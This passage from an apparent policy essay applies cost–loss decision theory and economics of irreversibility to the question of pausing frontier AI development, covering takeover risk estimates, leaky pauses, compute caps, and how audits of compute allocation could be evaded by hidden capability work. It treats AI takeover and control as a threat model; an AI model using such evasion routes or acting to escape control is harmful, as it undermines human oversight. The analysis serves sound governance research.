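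Like Bostrom's 97% limit, these figures compare adopting AI with never adopting it, so we can't use them to decide whether to pause for a year. But the upper limit on well-being implies that postponing even infinite wealth by a year costs at most about one year's output, or 100 units. Because extinction would destroy the chance of that wealth, V also rises, but by at most a sixth. If C₁ is 100 and q is 5%, the threshold stays at about 0.3%. If q is 1%, it rises from 1.7% to about 5%. So for people who accept a γ of 2 or more, wealth is a strong reason not to pause only if catastrophe is unlikely, and longer lives are a better reason at any level of risk.

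### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The 2025 paper assumes that AI development will go ahead and examines what share of income people should spend on making it safer. In the baseline case, people care only about their own lives, and AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

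Jones finds that the present generation should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If they also care about one future generation of the same size, the share rises to 29.5%. In 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%, and about two-thirds of the runs justified spending at least 1%. In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

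A rough rule separates those cases. It multiplies the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the lives that risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and the best budget is 15.8% of GDP. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

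The same value of life also gives a break-even point for a pause. A pause costing 2% of a year's output pays for itself if it reduces the overall chance of extinction, pq, by 0.02/116, or about 1 in 5,800. With a 10% credence in takeoff and a q of 5%, the overall chance is 1 in 200, so the pause would need to remove about 3.4% of that risk. Anyone who accepts these numbers but rejects a pause has to believe that it would barely reduce the risk, that it would delay something much more valuable than ordinary output, or that it would itself be dangerous.

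### When all future generations count

So far, V has covered only people alive today. Bostrom (2003) calculated how much larger it becomes if we count everyone who might ever live. If humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and each of its roughly 10 trillion stars supported 10 billion people, the population would be 10²³. By this estimate, each second of delay in settling it would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, the number would be far greater.

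Bostrom still concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of millions of years would waste only a small share of the future, while extinction would waste all of it. Reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who wants to maximize the total well-being of everyone who will ever live should therefore put reducing that risk before almost everything else.

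The cost–loss rule's threshold for pausing, C/(qV), approaches zero as V grows. If we value each of the 10²³ people like a person alive today, q is 1% and C stays at 2, the threshold is about one in 700 trillion. Keeping C at 2 understates the case against pausing, because a pause might also delay settlement. If the delay removes one year from a billion-year future, C and L both grow with the number of future people, and the threshold levels off at one in ten million. No real evidence could bring anyone's credence in takeoff below that, so the rule would recommend a pause this year and every year after.

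Critics can fairly call a rule useless if it gives the same answer whatever the evidence. There are several ways to avoid this, some better than others.

### Limits and discounts

Jones's upper limit on well-being doesn't help by itself, because it applies to each person separately, and the number of people can still grow without limit. The limit has to apply to the total. Suppose all future people together could never count for more than 100 times as much as those alive today. With a q of 1%, L is then at most about 11,700, and the threshold can't fall below about 0.017%. Such a limit keeps L finite, but economics gives no reason to choose 100 instead of 10 or 10,000. A limit also implies that saving twice as many lives is hardly better when the total is already close to it, which is hard to accept.

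Discounting the future also keeps V finite. With a constant population and v at 6, everyone's future is worth 200 years of today's consumption at a 3% discount rate, 600 years at 1%, and 6,000 years at 0.1%. If we treat consumption as equal to output and q is 1%, the corresponding thresholds are 1%, 0.33% and 0.033%. Population growth offsets the discount, and V becomes infinite again if the population grows at the discount rate.

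Many philosophers think it is wrong to care less about people merely because they will be born later. A better reason to discount the distant future is that humanity might not survive to enjoy it. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, it can expect to last only 1,000 years even if AI never destroys it. But that risk might fall as technology improves, and the discount should then fall too.

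Jones finds that giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and no discounting cuts it to zero. If the singularity also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. But a one-year pause would deprive very few of those generations of that benefit, so this result is an argument against giving up AI permanently.

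### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar infinity without relying on future generations. His dismal theorem, which he applied to climate change, has two main assumptions. The first is a "fat tail", where the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. For example, if every tenfold increase in harm only halves the probability, each step adds five times as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows forever. The second is that the harm from falling consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to sacrifice almost everything to protect itself against the worst cases.

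William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. A society that met them would pay unlimited sums to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, and no society behaves like that. Robert Pindyck showed that if there is a limit on how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth to someone with almost nothing, the amount society should pay is finite and can even be smaller with a fat tail than with a thin one.

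The value of a statistical life supports the critics, because people accept small risks of death for a finite price. The harm to people alive today is also limited if death is the worst that can happen to them, because a catastrophe can at most kill everyone. The theorem therefore adds little to the case for pausing, unless takeoff could lead to something much worse than extinction or the calculation includes future generations.

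### A pause can put the future at risk too

All these replies try to make V smaller. A better one accepts that V may be enormous and asks whether pausing could also destroy it. Let r be the probability that the pause itself causes a catastrophe of the same size. For a pause that otherwise gives full protection, the expected cost of pausing is C + rV, and that of carrying on is pqV. Pausing is cheaper when

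**p > (C/V + r) / q**

As V grows, C/V approaches zero and the threshold approaches r/q rather than zero. If q is 20%, that limit is 0.5% when r is 0.1% and 10% when r is 2%. The number of future people no longer matters, because it multiplies both sides equally.

A rule that recommends pausing every year would have a very high r. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, so a halt that never ended could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Settling other galaxies, for example, would require the pause to end.

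A temporary pause has a lower r, but it is not zero. A pause leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that better technology might reduce. In the spending paper, Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", and that faster growth may be the safest way through it. Existing AI models also remain in use during a pause. *Risk Ceilings* distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which a pause stops, from the danger of having the current model in the world, which continues every month.

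The institute's forecasts give a rough idea of the size of the first danger. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that an AI-related one will. The difference is 5 percentage points over about 75 years, so a one-year pause would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk, even if advanced AI would have eliminated all of that danger. Most such catastrophes would also fall far short of extinction.

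The political dangers could be larger. If enforcing a pause had a 1% chance (r) of creating a permanent worldwide tyranny, and that were as bad as extinction, the threshold would be 5% with a q of 20%. Nobody can measure r, and being unsure whether it is 0.1% or 1% makes the threshold uncertain by a factor of ten. But this uncertainty is about how governments would run a pause, and they can reduce r by choosing a design that is easier to inspect and harder to make permanent.

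## Pauses that leak or end too soon

The design of a pause also determines how much of the loss it prevents. Similarly, salting roads prevents only some crashes, partly because salt works poorly on very cold nights. Forecasters therefore split the loss into a part that the precaution would prevent and a part that would happen anyway, and count only the first part in favour of acting. If salting costs $2,000 and would avert $12,000 of a $20,000 loss (illustrative figures), a highway department should salt when the chance of ice exceeds 2,000/12,000, or 17%. The threshold would be 10% if salting averted the whole loss.

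For an AI pause, the preventable part is eL, where e is the protection fraction. If the pause costs the same whether or not takeoff has begun, the general rule becomes

**p\* = C / (eL)**

In the running example, a pause that prevents half the loss has a threshold of 2/10, or 20%, twice the basic one. At e = 0.1, the pause prevents a loss of 2 and costs 2, so no credence justifies it. If pausing a real takeoff costs more, the pause stops being worthwhile at a higher e. With C₁ at 6, a pause that prevents half the loss has a threshold of 33%, and the pause is never worthwhile once e falls to 0.3.

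A leaky pause can still be worthwhile if the potential loss is large. If L is 580, which corresponds to a 5% chance of extinction, the threshold is only 3.4% even when e is 0.1. But if a pause makes the outcome of a takeoff worse, e is negative, and the pause does more harm the larger L is.

### Rivals who carry on

A country that pauses alone leaves its rivals free to continue. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America, so an American halt would slow them too. By these estimates, a national pause can last about a year before the rival's models become the main danger. An international agreement could last for years or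 decades.

The AI Futures Project's most concrete proposal would use up about that much time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their example of a company without a cap, that share is 64%, and serving customers takes 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable system.

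Leicht thinks it is a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to one of his earlier essays, lists his reasons for thinking the present position is a good one: there is little spare computing power, several developers share the lead, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. The reply objects that he implicitly treats a pause as a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures. If people learn something useful during the pause, their chances after it should be better than before. Leicht's argument is therefore most convincing against a pause in which people learn nothing useful, though a country could still lose its favourable position while its researchers learn.

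There is also dispute about how much worse that position would be. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having nine times as much computing power as China is the main American advantage and matters more than a lead of a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the United States gave up some of its lead, it could then match China's pace with a fraction of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. This suggests that the United States could lose a few months without losing the race, but the argument supports a complete halt less well because Parrack is defending a slowdown.

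The lead is also worth little if China can steal the models. Parrack argues, as do Lifland and colleagues, that American companies could use the extra time to guard against theft, and so might even end up further ahead.

Leaks reduce e in proportion to the share of the danger that comes from developers outside the pause. Suppose that share is 30%, and the pause removes 80% of the danger from developers inside it. Then e is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and the threshold rises to 18%. It would rise less if the paused companies published their safety research and the others used it.

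### Work that inspectors miss

Companies covered by a pause might also continue development in secret. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on the resources for AI research depends on knowing how companies use their computing power. This includes rules that don't mention computing power, such as a ban on using new models internally, because a company could break them on chips that nobody monitors.

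In the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how the checks could work. Each company would log everything that runs on its chips, sort the work into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. Dean and Larsen judge that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the checks.

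An error of that size matters when the cap is tight. If the error is 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15% for capability research could be using 21%. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a company that cut its share from 64% to 15% would do research at 48% of its previous speed, and the hidden work would raise this to 57%. Most of the slowdown would remain, but Leicht thinks such limits look fairly easy to game, and the pressure to do so would grow as rivals caught up.

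Inspectors also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and the two overlap heavily. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to reserve a minimum of about 5% of their computing power for safety at first, and about 25% once the rules worked. Companies would have to publish the results of their safety work and nearly all of its code, so if one used the reserved computing power to improve its models, its competitors would benefit from work it had paid for.

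### What a year of safety research buys

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how the use of a pause affects the danger in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the AI Futures Project's takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. A laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger in any month is

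**hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−S)**

State hazard is the monthly danger of using the current model. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger one, per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which accumulates and protects every later model. Each time S rises by 0.69, the hazard halves. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

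A pause stops only the step hazard. If progress slows without new safety knowledge, the laboratory still takes every step and spends longer with each dangerous model.

The model's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 75% risk at full speed and the year a rival would need to catch up. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so Gan chose a productivity for that research that matches the project's view that regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. The model represents this regulation as a year's pause with 5% of computing power used for safety. At that productivity, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. The model therefore can't be used to show that pauses work, only to work out what the project's beliefs about one pause imply for others.

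The next table applies Gan's formula to a 12-month pause at the start of the period, after which the laboratory resumes at its original pace. The protection fraction is the proportional fall from the 75% risk, and the thresholds use the illustrative values C = 2 and L = 20.

| During the pause | Speed of safety learning | Remaining risk | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research teaches nothing | Zero | 76% | −0.01 | None |
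| All computing power serves customers | Half the usual speed | 57% | 0.24 | 42% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | Usual speed | 40% | 0.47 | 21% |
| Safety research also gets the capability share | 2.2 times the usual speed | 15% | 0.80 | 12.5% |

All four pauses are the same length and delay capabilities by the same amount, but someone who thinks takeoff is 30% likely should support the two that fund safety research and oppose the other two.

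Gan's main policy, learn-then-replay, goes further. For a year the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research. It then repeats the original development path, with every milestone 12 months late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the repeat takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety research. Customers get nothing until development finishes in month 30.

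The aim is to keep the danger below a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the combined ceiling, so it has to halve almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so no policy could finish in under 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the 12 that a rival allows. A policy can therefore meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Learn-then-replay needs 69% of that productivity, mainly because the 57% minimum leaves out step hazard. Step hazard doubles the danger at the last milestone, so one more halving is required.

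If safety research is exactly 69% as productive as Gan assumes, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If regulators could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, they could choose a version that withholds less from customers. The laboratory would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services, or about half of two-year services, and the risk would also be 8% if productivity is exactly as assumed. The loss percentages measure AI services, so they can't replace C in the cost–loss rule.

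The 8% figure holds only if knowledge gained from early models works just as well on later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as capabilities grew, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Gan also assumes that laboratories obey, and models the rival only as a deadline.

### When the pause ends

Political support might collapse before the year is over. If computing used for capabilities work moves to safety work, Gan's formula gives a remaining risk of 55% after a three-month pause (e = 0.27), 37% after six months (e = 0.51) and 15% after twelve (e = 0.80). The first months reduce the risk most, because each month removes the same proportion of the remaining risk.

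A shorter pause also costs less. If six months cost 1 instead of 2, the threshold is 1/(0.51 × 20), or about 10%, compared with 12.5% for a full year. Someone with an 11% credence should therefore support a six-month pause but oppose a twelve-month one. Above about 17%, the full year has the lower expected cost because the extra protection outweighs the cost of the extra delay.

This assumes that the laboratory resumes at its original pace, but it might go faster. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. One of its questions is whether a laboratory that pauses would resume its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been. In Gan's scenario, a three-year halt would leave a laboratory with 64 times as much computing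 power, enough to do research eight times as fast. Lifland and colleagues call unused computing power "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. For that reason, their plan for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

An older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. After a jump, people have less time to evaluate a system, work out how to improve it and intervene. On this view, a pause that ends in a jump could easily have a negative effect.

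Gan's model can give the opposite result. Suppose the laboratory learns nothing from safety research but resumes with all the computing power that has accumulated. A year's pause at the start then lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory later spends less time with each dangerous model. In Gan's model, an advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, as the essay claims, catching up could raise the risk. This is plausible enough that a laboratory shouldn't be free to catch up at full speed. Learn-then-replay avoids the problem by holding the laboratory to the original pace.

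Other rules also increase the risk in the model when safety research achieves nothing. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power makes the takeoff a year longer and raises the risk by 5.4 points, so e is about −0.07. Forcing researchers to use models that are 21 months old raises the risk by 16.8 points, so e is −0.22. This rule does more harm because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. In the running example, an e of −0.22 would raise the cost of a takeoff that is certain to happen from 20 to about 26.5, including the cost of the pause.

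### Getting more protection for the cost

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the company's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each would gain 84 days, and only if no research continued and no overhang built up during the waits. He compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. According to Lifland, the waits would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by only about four weeks.

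By Gan's formula, a complete one-month pause with the usual safety research has an e of about 0.04, so it leaves almost all the danger in place, as Häggström says. But in the running example it still prevents an expected loss of 0.08 at a 10% credence, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that, which is a twenty-fifth of the figure for the year-long pause. Häggström's better point is that Anthropic has other options, including stopping altogether, and a small measure can be worth its cost and still be a poor substitute for a larger one.

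Companies can also reduce the risk without delaying capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. With most of that safety work done early, the risk falls from 75% to 51% (a protection fraction of 0.32), or from 25% to 14% (0.44) for people who start with a lower estimate. For the same loss of customer services, the best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Taking computing power only from customers gives a rival no time to catch up, so it is a good first step for a country that fears losing its lead, though it leaves far more risk than learn-then-replay.

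Putting computing power into safety early also holds up best when the assumptions change. *Risk Ceilings* compares several rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lowers the risk by 15 to 71 points, and a pause that moves capability computing to safety lowers it by 21 to 68. A monthly risk ceiling that slows development only when the danger gets too high can lower the risk by as much as 74 points or raise it by as much as 24. Making researchers use older models can lower it by as much as 36 points or raise it by as much as 12.

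Among rules that slow research, caps on computing power have some evidence in their favour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

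A cap also frees computing power that companies can sell. In Larsen and Dean's example, under a cap of about 20%, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share used for research that doesn't improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. This split keeps the cost down, but the earlier table suggests that moving more of the freed computing power to safety would provide much more protection.

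At the productivity Gan assumes, the 4.1% version of learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk and the 13% version leaves 2%, so tripling the cost raises e only from 0.89 to 0.97. The main reason to choose the 13% version is that it still meets the ceiling if safety research is less productive than expected. Better measurements of how much safety research reduces the danger could therefore show that the 4.1% version is enough, which would cut the cost of meeting the ceiling by about two-thirds.

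## When waiting for clearer evidence is worth more than acting now

The basic rule compares pausing today with never pausing. But a minister who doesn't pause today can look at the evidence again in three months. Even a minister who thinks takeoff is 30% likely, well above the 10% threshold, may do better to let development continue for those three months and then decide.

Jewson and colleagues describe the same choice for the organizer of an outdoor event on Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday is cheap and cancelling on Friday costs more, but Friday's forecast will probably be better. The organizer has to decide whether the better forecast is worth the extra cost.

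### Quasi-option value

Economists first studied this problem for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an irreversible development on land whose future value would become clearer with time. Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Leaving the land alone lets people use what they learn later, and the extra value this adds is called quasi-option value.

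Suppose developing a valley brings a gain of 1 now. In later years, development brings a gain of 10 if the valley's wildlife is unimportant, which is 60% likely, and a loss of 8 if the wildlife is precious (all figures are illustrative). The later years are worth 2.8 on average, so developing now is worth 3.8. A planner who ignores the chance to learn would value waiting at only 2.8 and develop now. But a planner who waits and learns the answer will develop only if the wildlife is unimportant, which makes waiting worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The quasi-option value is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, which is enough to reverse the decision. If the immediate gain were 4, developing now would be worth 6.8 and would still be the better choice.

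Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, used a model of this kind to answer the economist Myrick Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. If information arrives by itself, quasi-option value can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore the information. Freeman had measured the whole advantage of preserving over developing, which can be negative. Both sides agreed that quasi-option value should not be added as a separate benefit, because a correct comparison of the choices already includes it.

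Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business investment. A firm that can build a factory now or wait to see where prices go holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. They define the option's value as how much more the firm's best plan is worth when it can wait than when it must choose now or never. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two ideas are formally equivalent, since both require that people learn by waiting and remain free to act on what they learn.

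The two values can still differ in size. The best plan for the valley is worth 6 if the planner can wait and 3.8 if not, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is 2.2, while the quasi-option value is 3.2. Quasi-option value measures how much learning improves the choice to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's value measures how much it improves the decision as a whole. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) also draws this distinction. Dixit and Pindyck's value is more useful for a pause because it is the most a minister should pay to be able to decide later.

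### The threshold with three choices

Let w be the share of the loss L that becomes unavoidable during the wait, and suppose that the next signal will be perfect.

1. Pausing now costs C.
2. If takeoff has not begun, a minister who waits will learn this and carry on, at no cost.
3. If takeoff has begun, the wait loses wL, and the minister then pays C for a pause that prevents the rest. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p(wL + C).
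4. Pausing now is cheaper when C is less than p(wL + C), which gives **p > C/(C + wL)**.

With C = 2 and L = 20, the threshold is 50% if w is 0.1 and 17% if w is 0.5. It is back to 10% if w is 0.9 or higher, because a later pause could then prevent a loss of at most 2, which is no more than the pause costs. Waiting cannot cost more than never pausing, since a minister who waits can still decide not to pause.

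For the minister with a 30% credence, pausing now has a cost of 2. If w is 0.1, waiting has an expected cost of 1.2, so the option to wait is worth 0.8. If w is 0.5, waiting has an expected cost of 3.6, so the minister should pause now.

Nobody knows w, but the length of a takeoff gives a rough idea. Lifland and colleagues expect the most dangerous period to last 18 months at full speed. METR's assessment of Anthropic took nearly three months from start to publication. If the chance of the loss becoming unavoidable were spread evenly over the 18 months, waiting three months for a second assessment would put w at about 17% and the threshold at about 38%. But Olson reported that the white paper behind September's warning describes one scenario in which a year's worth of advances happens in weeks. At that speed, three months could use up most of the time for action, and waiting would have little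 or no advantage.

### How good the next signal has to be

A real assessment would leave some doubt, so after waiting, the minister could still miss a takeoff or pause for a false alarm, and would have lost the time either way. The table gives the credence above which pausing now is best, assuming that a minister who waits uses the best possible cut-off for the new signal.

| Quality of the next signal | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
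|---|---|---|---|
| No information (d′ = 0) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| d′ = 1 | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| d′ = 2 | 31% | 13% | 10% |
| d′ = 3 | 42% | 15% | 10% |
| Perfect | 50% | 17% | 10% |

The minister with a 30% credence should wait for a signal with a d′ of 2 if waiting puts only a tenth of the loss at risk, but should pause now if the signal's d′ is 1. When waiting puts half the loss at risk, even a perfect signal raises the threshold for pausing now by only seven percentage points. Kaivanto's amber zone, in which a regulator waits and monitors, therefore makes sense only if the next evidence will be informative and the wait is short compared with the takeoff.

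Jewson and colleagues found that the choice between acting now and waiting for the next forecast depends on probabilities of probabilities, meaning how likely the next forecast is to differ from the current one, and by how much. They tested a method based on this with real temperature forecasts. Overall, it led to better decisions than three simpler strategies, although the best of those did better in some settings. Weather services can estimate how much their forecasts improve from one day to the next because they keep long records, but assessments of AI takeoff are too new to have such records.

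### Decisions that come round again

Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, replaced the choice between protecting and not protecting with a choice between protecting and waiting. In their model of a base threatened by a hurricane, the commander can decide again every six hours, when a new forecast comes out. The commander should protect when C is less than pL minus the value of waiting. At a 30% credence and a w of 0.1, pL is 6 and the value of waiting for a perfect signal is 4.8. The difference, 1.2, is less than the pause's cost of 2, so the minister should wait, as before.

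In their model, preparation also gets more expensive as the storm approaches. A pause may get more expensive over time too, for example if companies commit more money to training runs. If a later pause cost 6 instead of 2, the threshold at a w of 0.1 would fall from 50% to 2/(6 + 2), or 25%.

In the basic cost–loss model, decisions are what Wilks calls static: each is either a one-off or independent of how the others turn out. In 1985 Allan Murphy and three colleagues published a dynamic version, which suits a fruit grower who must decide on every night of the frost season but can lose the crop only once. Let E be the expected cost of the nights still to come. Protecting tonight costs C, and the grower then faces E. Not protecting brings a probability p of losing L, after which there is nothing left to protect, and a probability 1 − p of facing E. Protecting is cheaper when

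**p > C/(L − E)**

The threshold is higher early in the season because a crop that still needs a lot of expensive protection is worth less to save. In 1988, Edward Epstein and Murphy extended the dynamic model to forecasts covering several periods ahead, which help a grower estimate E.

Suppose each year brings a separate 30% chance of a dangerous takeoff, and a year's pause costs 2 and prevents only that year's danger. In the final year, the threshold for pausing is 10%. With five more such years ahead, E is 10 and the threshold is 20%. With seven, E is 14 and the threshold is 33%, so a 30% chance no longer justifies a pause. Someone who expects to have to pause again every year, without the danger falling, has less reason to start. A pause that makes later years safer would lower E, which is another reason to use the time for safety research.

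### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Waiting is useful only if it produces evidence, and whether waiting is the cautious choice can depend on how people get that evidence. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which doesn't require the development in question, from dependent learning, which does. Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone clearing the forest. But a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development is stronger. How much development they need depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few exploratory wells might be enough.

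In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that how fast society learns about AI's harms does not depend on how widely AI is used. In their example, there is a 20% chance that AI will eventually cause a disaster, after an average of 20 years. If it does, half of the sectors using AI cannot switch back to older technology. The estimated chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Society does best to adopt AI gradually, starting where the potential damage is smallest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to the growth rate, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

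In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and faster growth makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay gives up relatively little. This holds when the damage would exceed the benefits, but in sectors where the damage would be small, a better technology should spread faster.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. In this two-period model, the more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm. Suppose, for illustration, that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, a regulator should allow AI only if the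 chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, it can be worth allowing at 35%, because a regulator who finds harm can stop after one period. The first period has an expected loss of 0.4, but there is a 65% chance of finding AI harmless and gaining another 0.9, which is worth about 0.59.

The next table shows how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption in Gans's model. Optimists are regulators who would adopt AI even without learning more, and pessimists are those who would not.

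| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning requires use** | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster or unchanged for pessimists |
| **Learning comes from laboratories** | Unchanged | Slower for optimists, unchanged for pessimists |

Gans is concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice and respond to. The model fits catastrophe badly, because if people learn that they can lose control of AI only by losing it, there is no second period in which to use that information. Learning in the laboratory is also limited, Gans points out, because tests may miss harms that appear only when large numbers of people change their behaviour.

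The distinction also applies to takeoff, though neither model is about it. METR detected an acceleration by comparing a company's recent progress with its earlier progress. A halted company would make no new progress to measure, so evidence about p comes mostly from continued development. Evidence about q, the chance that takeoff ends in catastrophe, depends less on further progress because researchers can study how to control the models they already have. A minister who mainly doubts that takeoff has begun therefore has more to learn by letting development continue under close observation, while one who mainly doubts that it would be dangerous has more to learn during a pause.

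Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. Their regulator knows less than the company developing the technology, and the company may care too little about the harm or gain too much from success. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The limit caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence arrives. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always have reason to follow. In their model, a company that chooses to go slower than the limit does no harm, because it can still stop if bad news comes later.

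This result gives some support to proposals for a waiting period that an agency can lengthen. But the model includes only one company and no foreign rival, so it leaves out the main downside of setting the limit too low.

### When both choices are hard to undo

In the valley, only development was irreversible, so the chance to learn always favoured waiting. With AI, both choices may be irreversible. People might never regain control after an unstopped takeoff, which favours early action. But a country that loses its lead during a pause may never recover it, and a regime that uses the pause to entrench itself may be just as hard to remove. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the harms it prevents. Its example is money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet.

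If a lost lead raised the cost of a pause to 6, whether the pause came now or later, the threshold at a w of 0.1 would rise from 50% to 75%. A minister therefore can't choose between pausing now and waiting based on irreversibility alone, because the better choice depends on how much each would destroy and how soon.

A short pause may keep more options open than either carrying on or committing to a long one. Suppose that three months cost 0.5, and that by the end the minister will know whether takeoff has begun. If it has, the pause continues and its total cost rises to 2. If not, development resumes. The expected cost is 0.5 + 1.5p, which is always less than the cost of committing to the full pause unless takeoff is certain. Compared with waiting for equally good evidence, the short pause is cheaper when

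**p > c/(c + wL)**

where c is the cost of the short pause. This is the three-choice threshold with a smaller cost. It is 20% when w is 0.1 and about 5% when w is 0.5, so a short pause can be worthwhile at a credence too low for a full one.

The calculation depends on evidence arriving while development is stopped. If researchers can measure takeoff only by continuing development, the minister will know no more after a three-month pause than before it. A partial slowdown might work better because evaluators could measure the progress that continued. The pause also has to be temporary, and each pause that officials lift because nothing happened may make the next warning less credible.

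### Braking before the cliff edge

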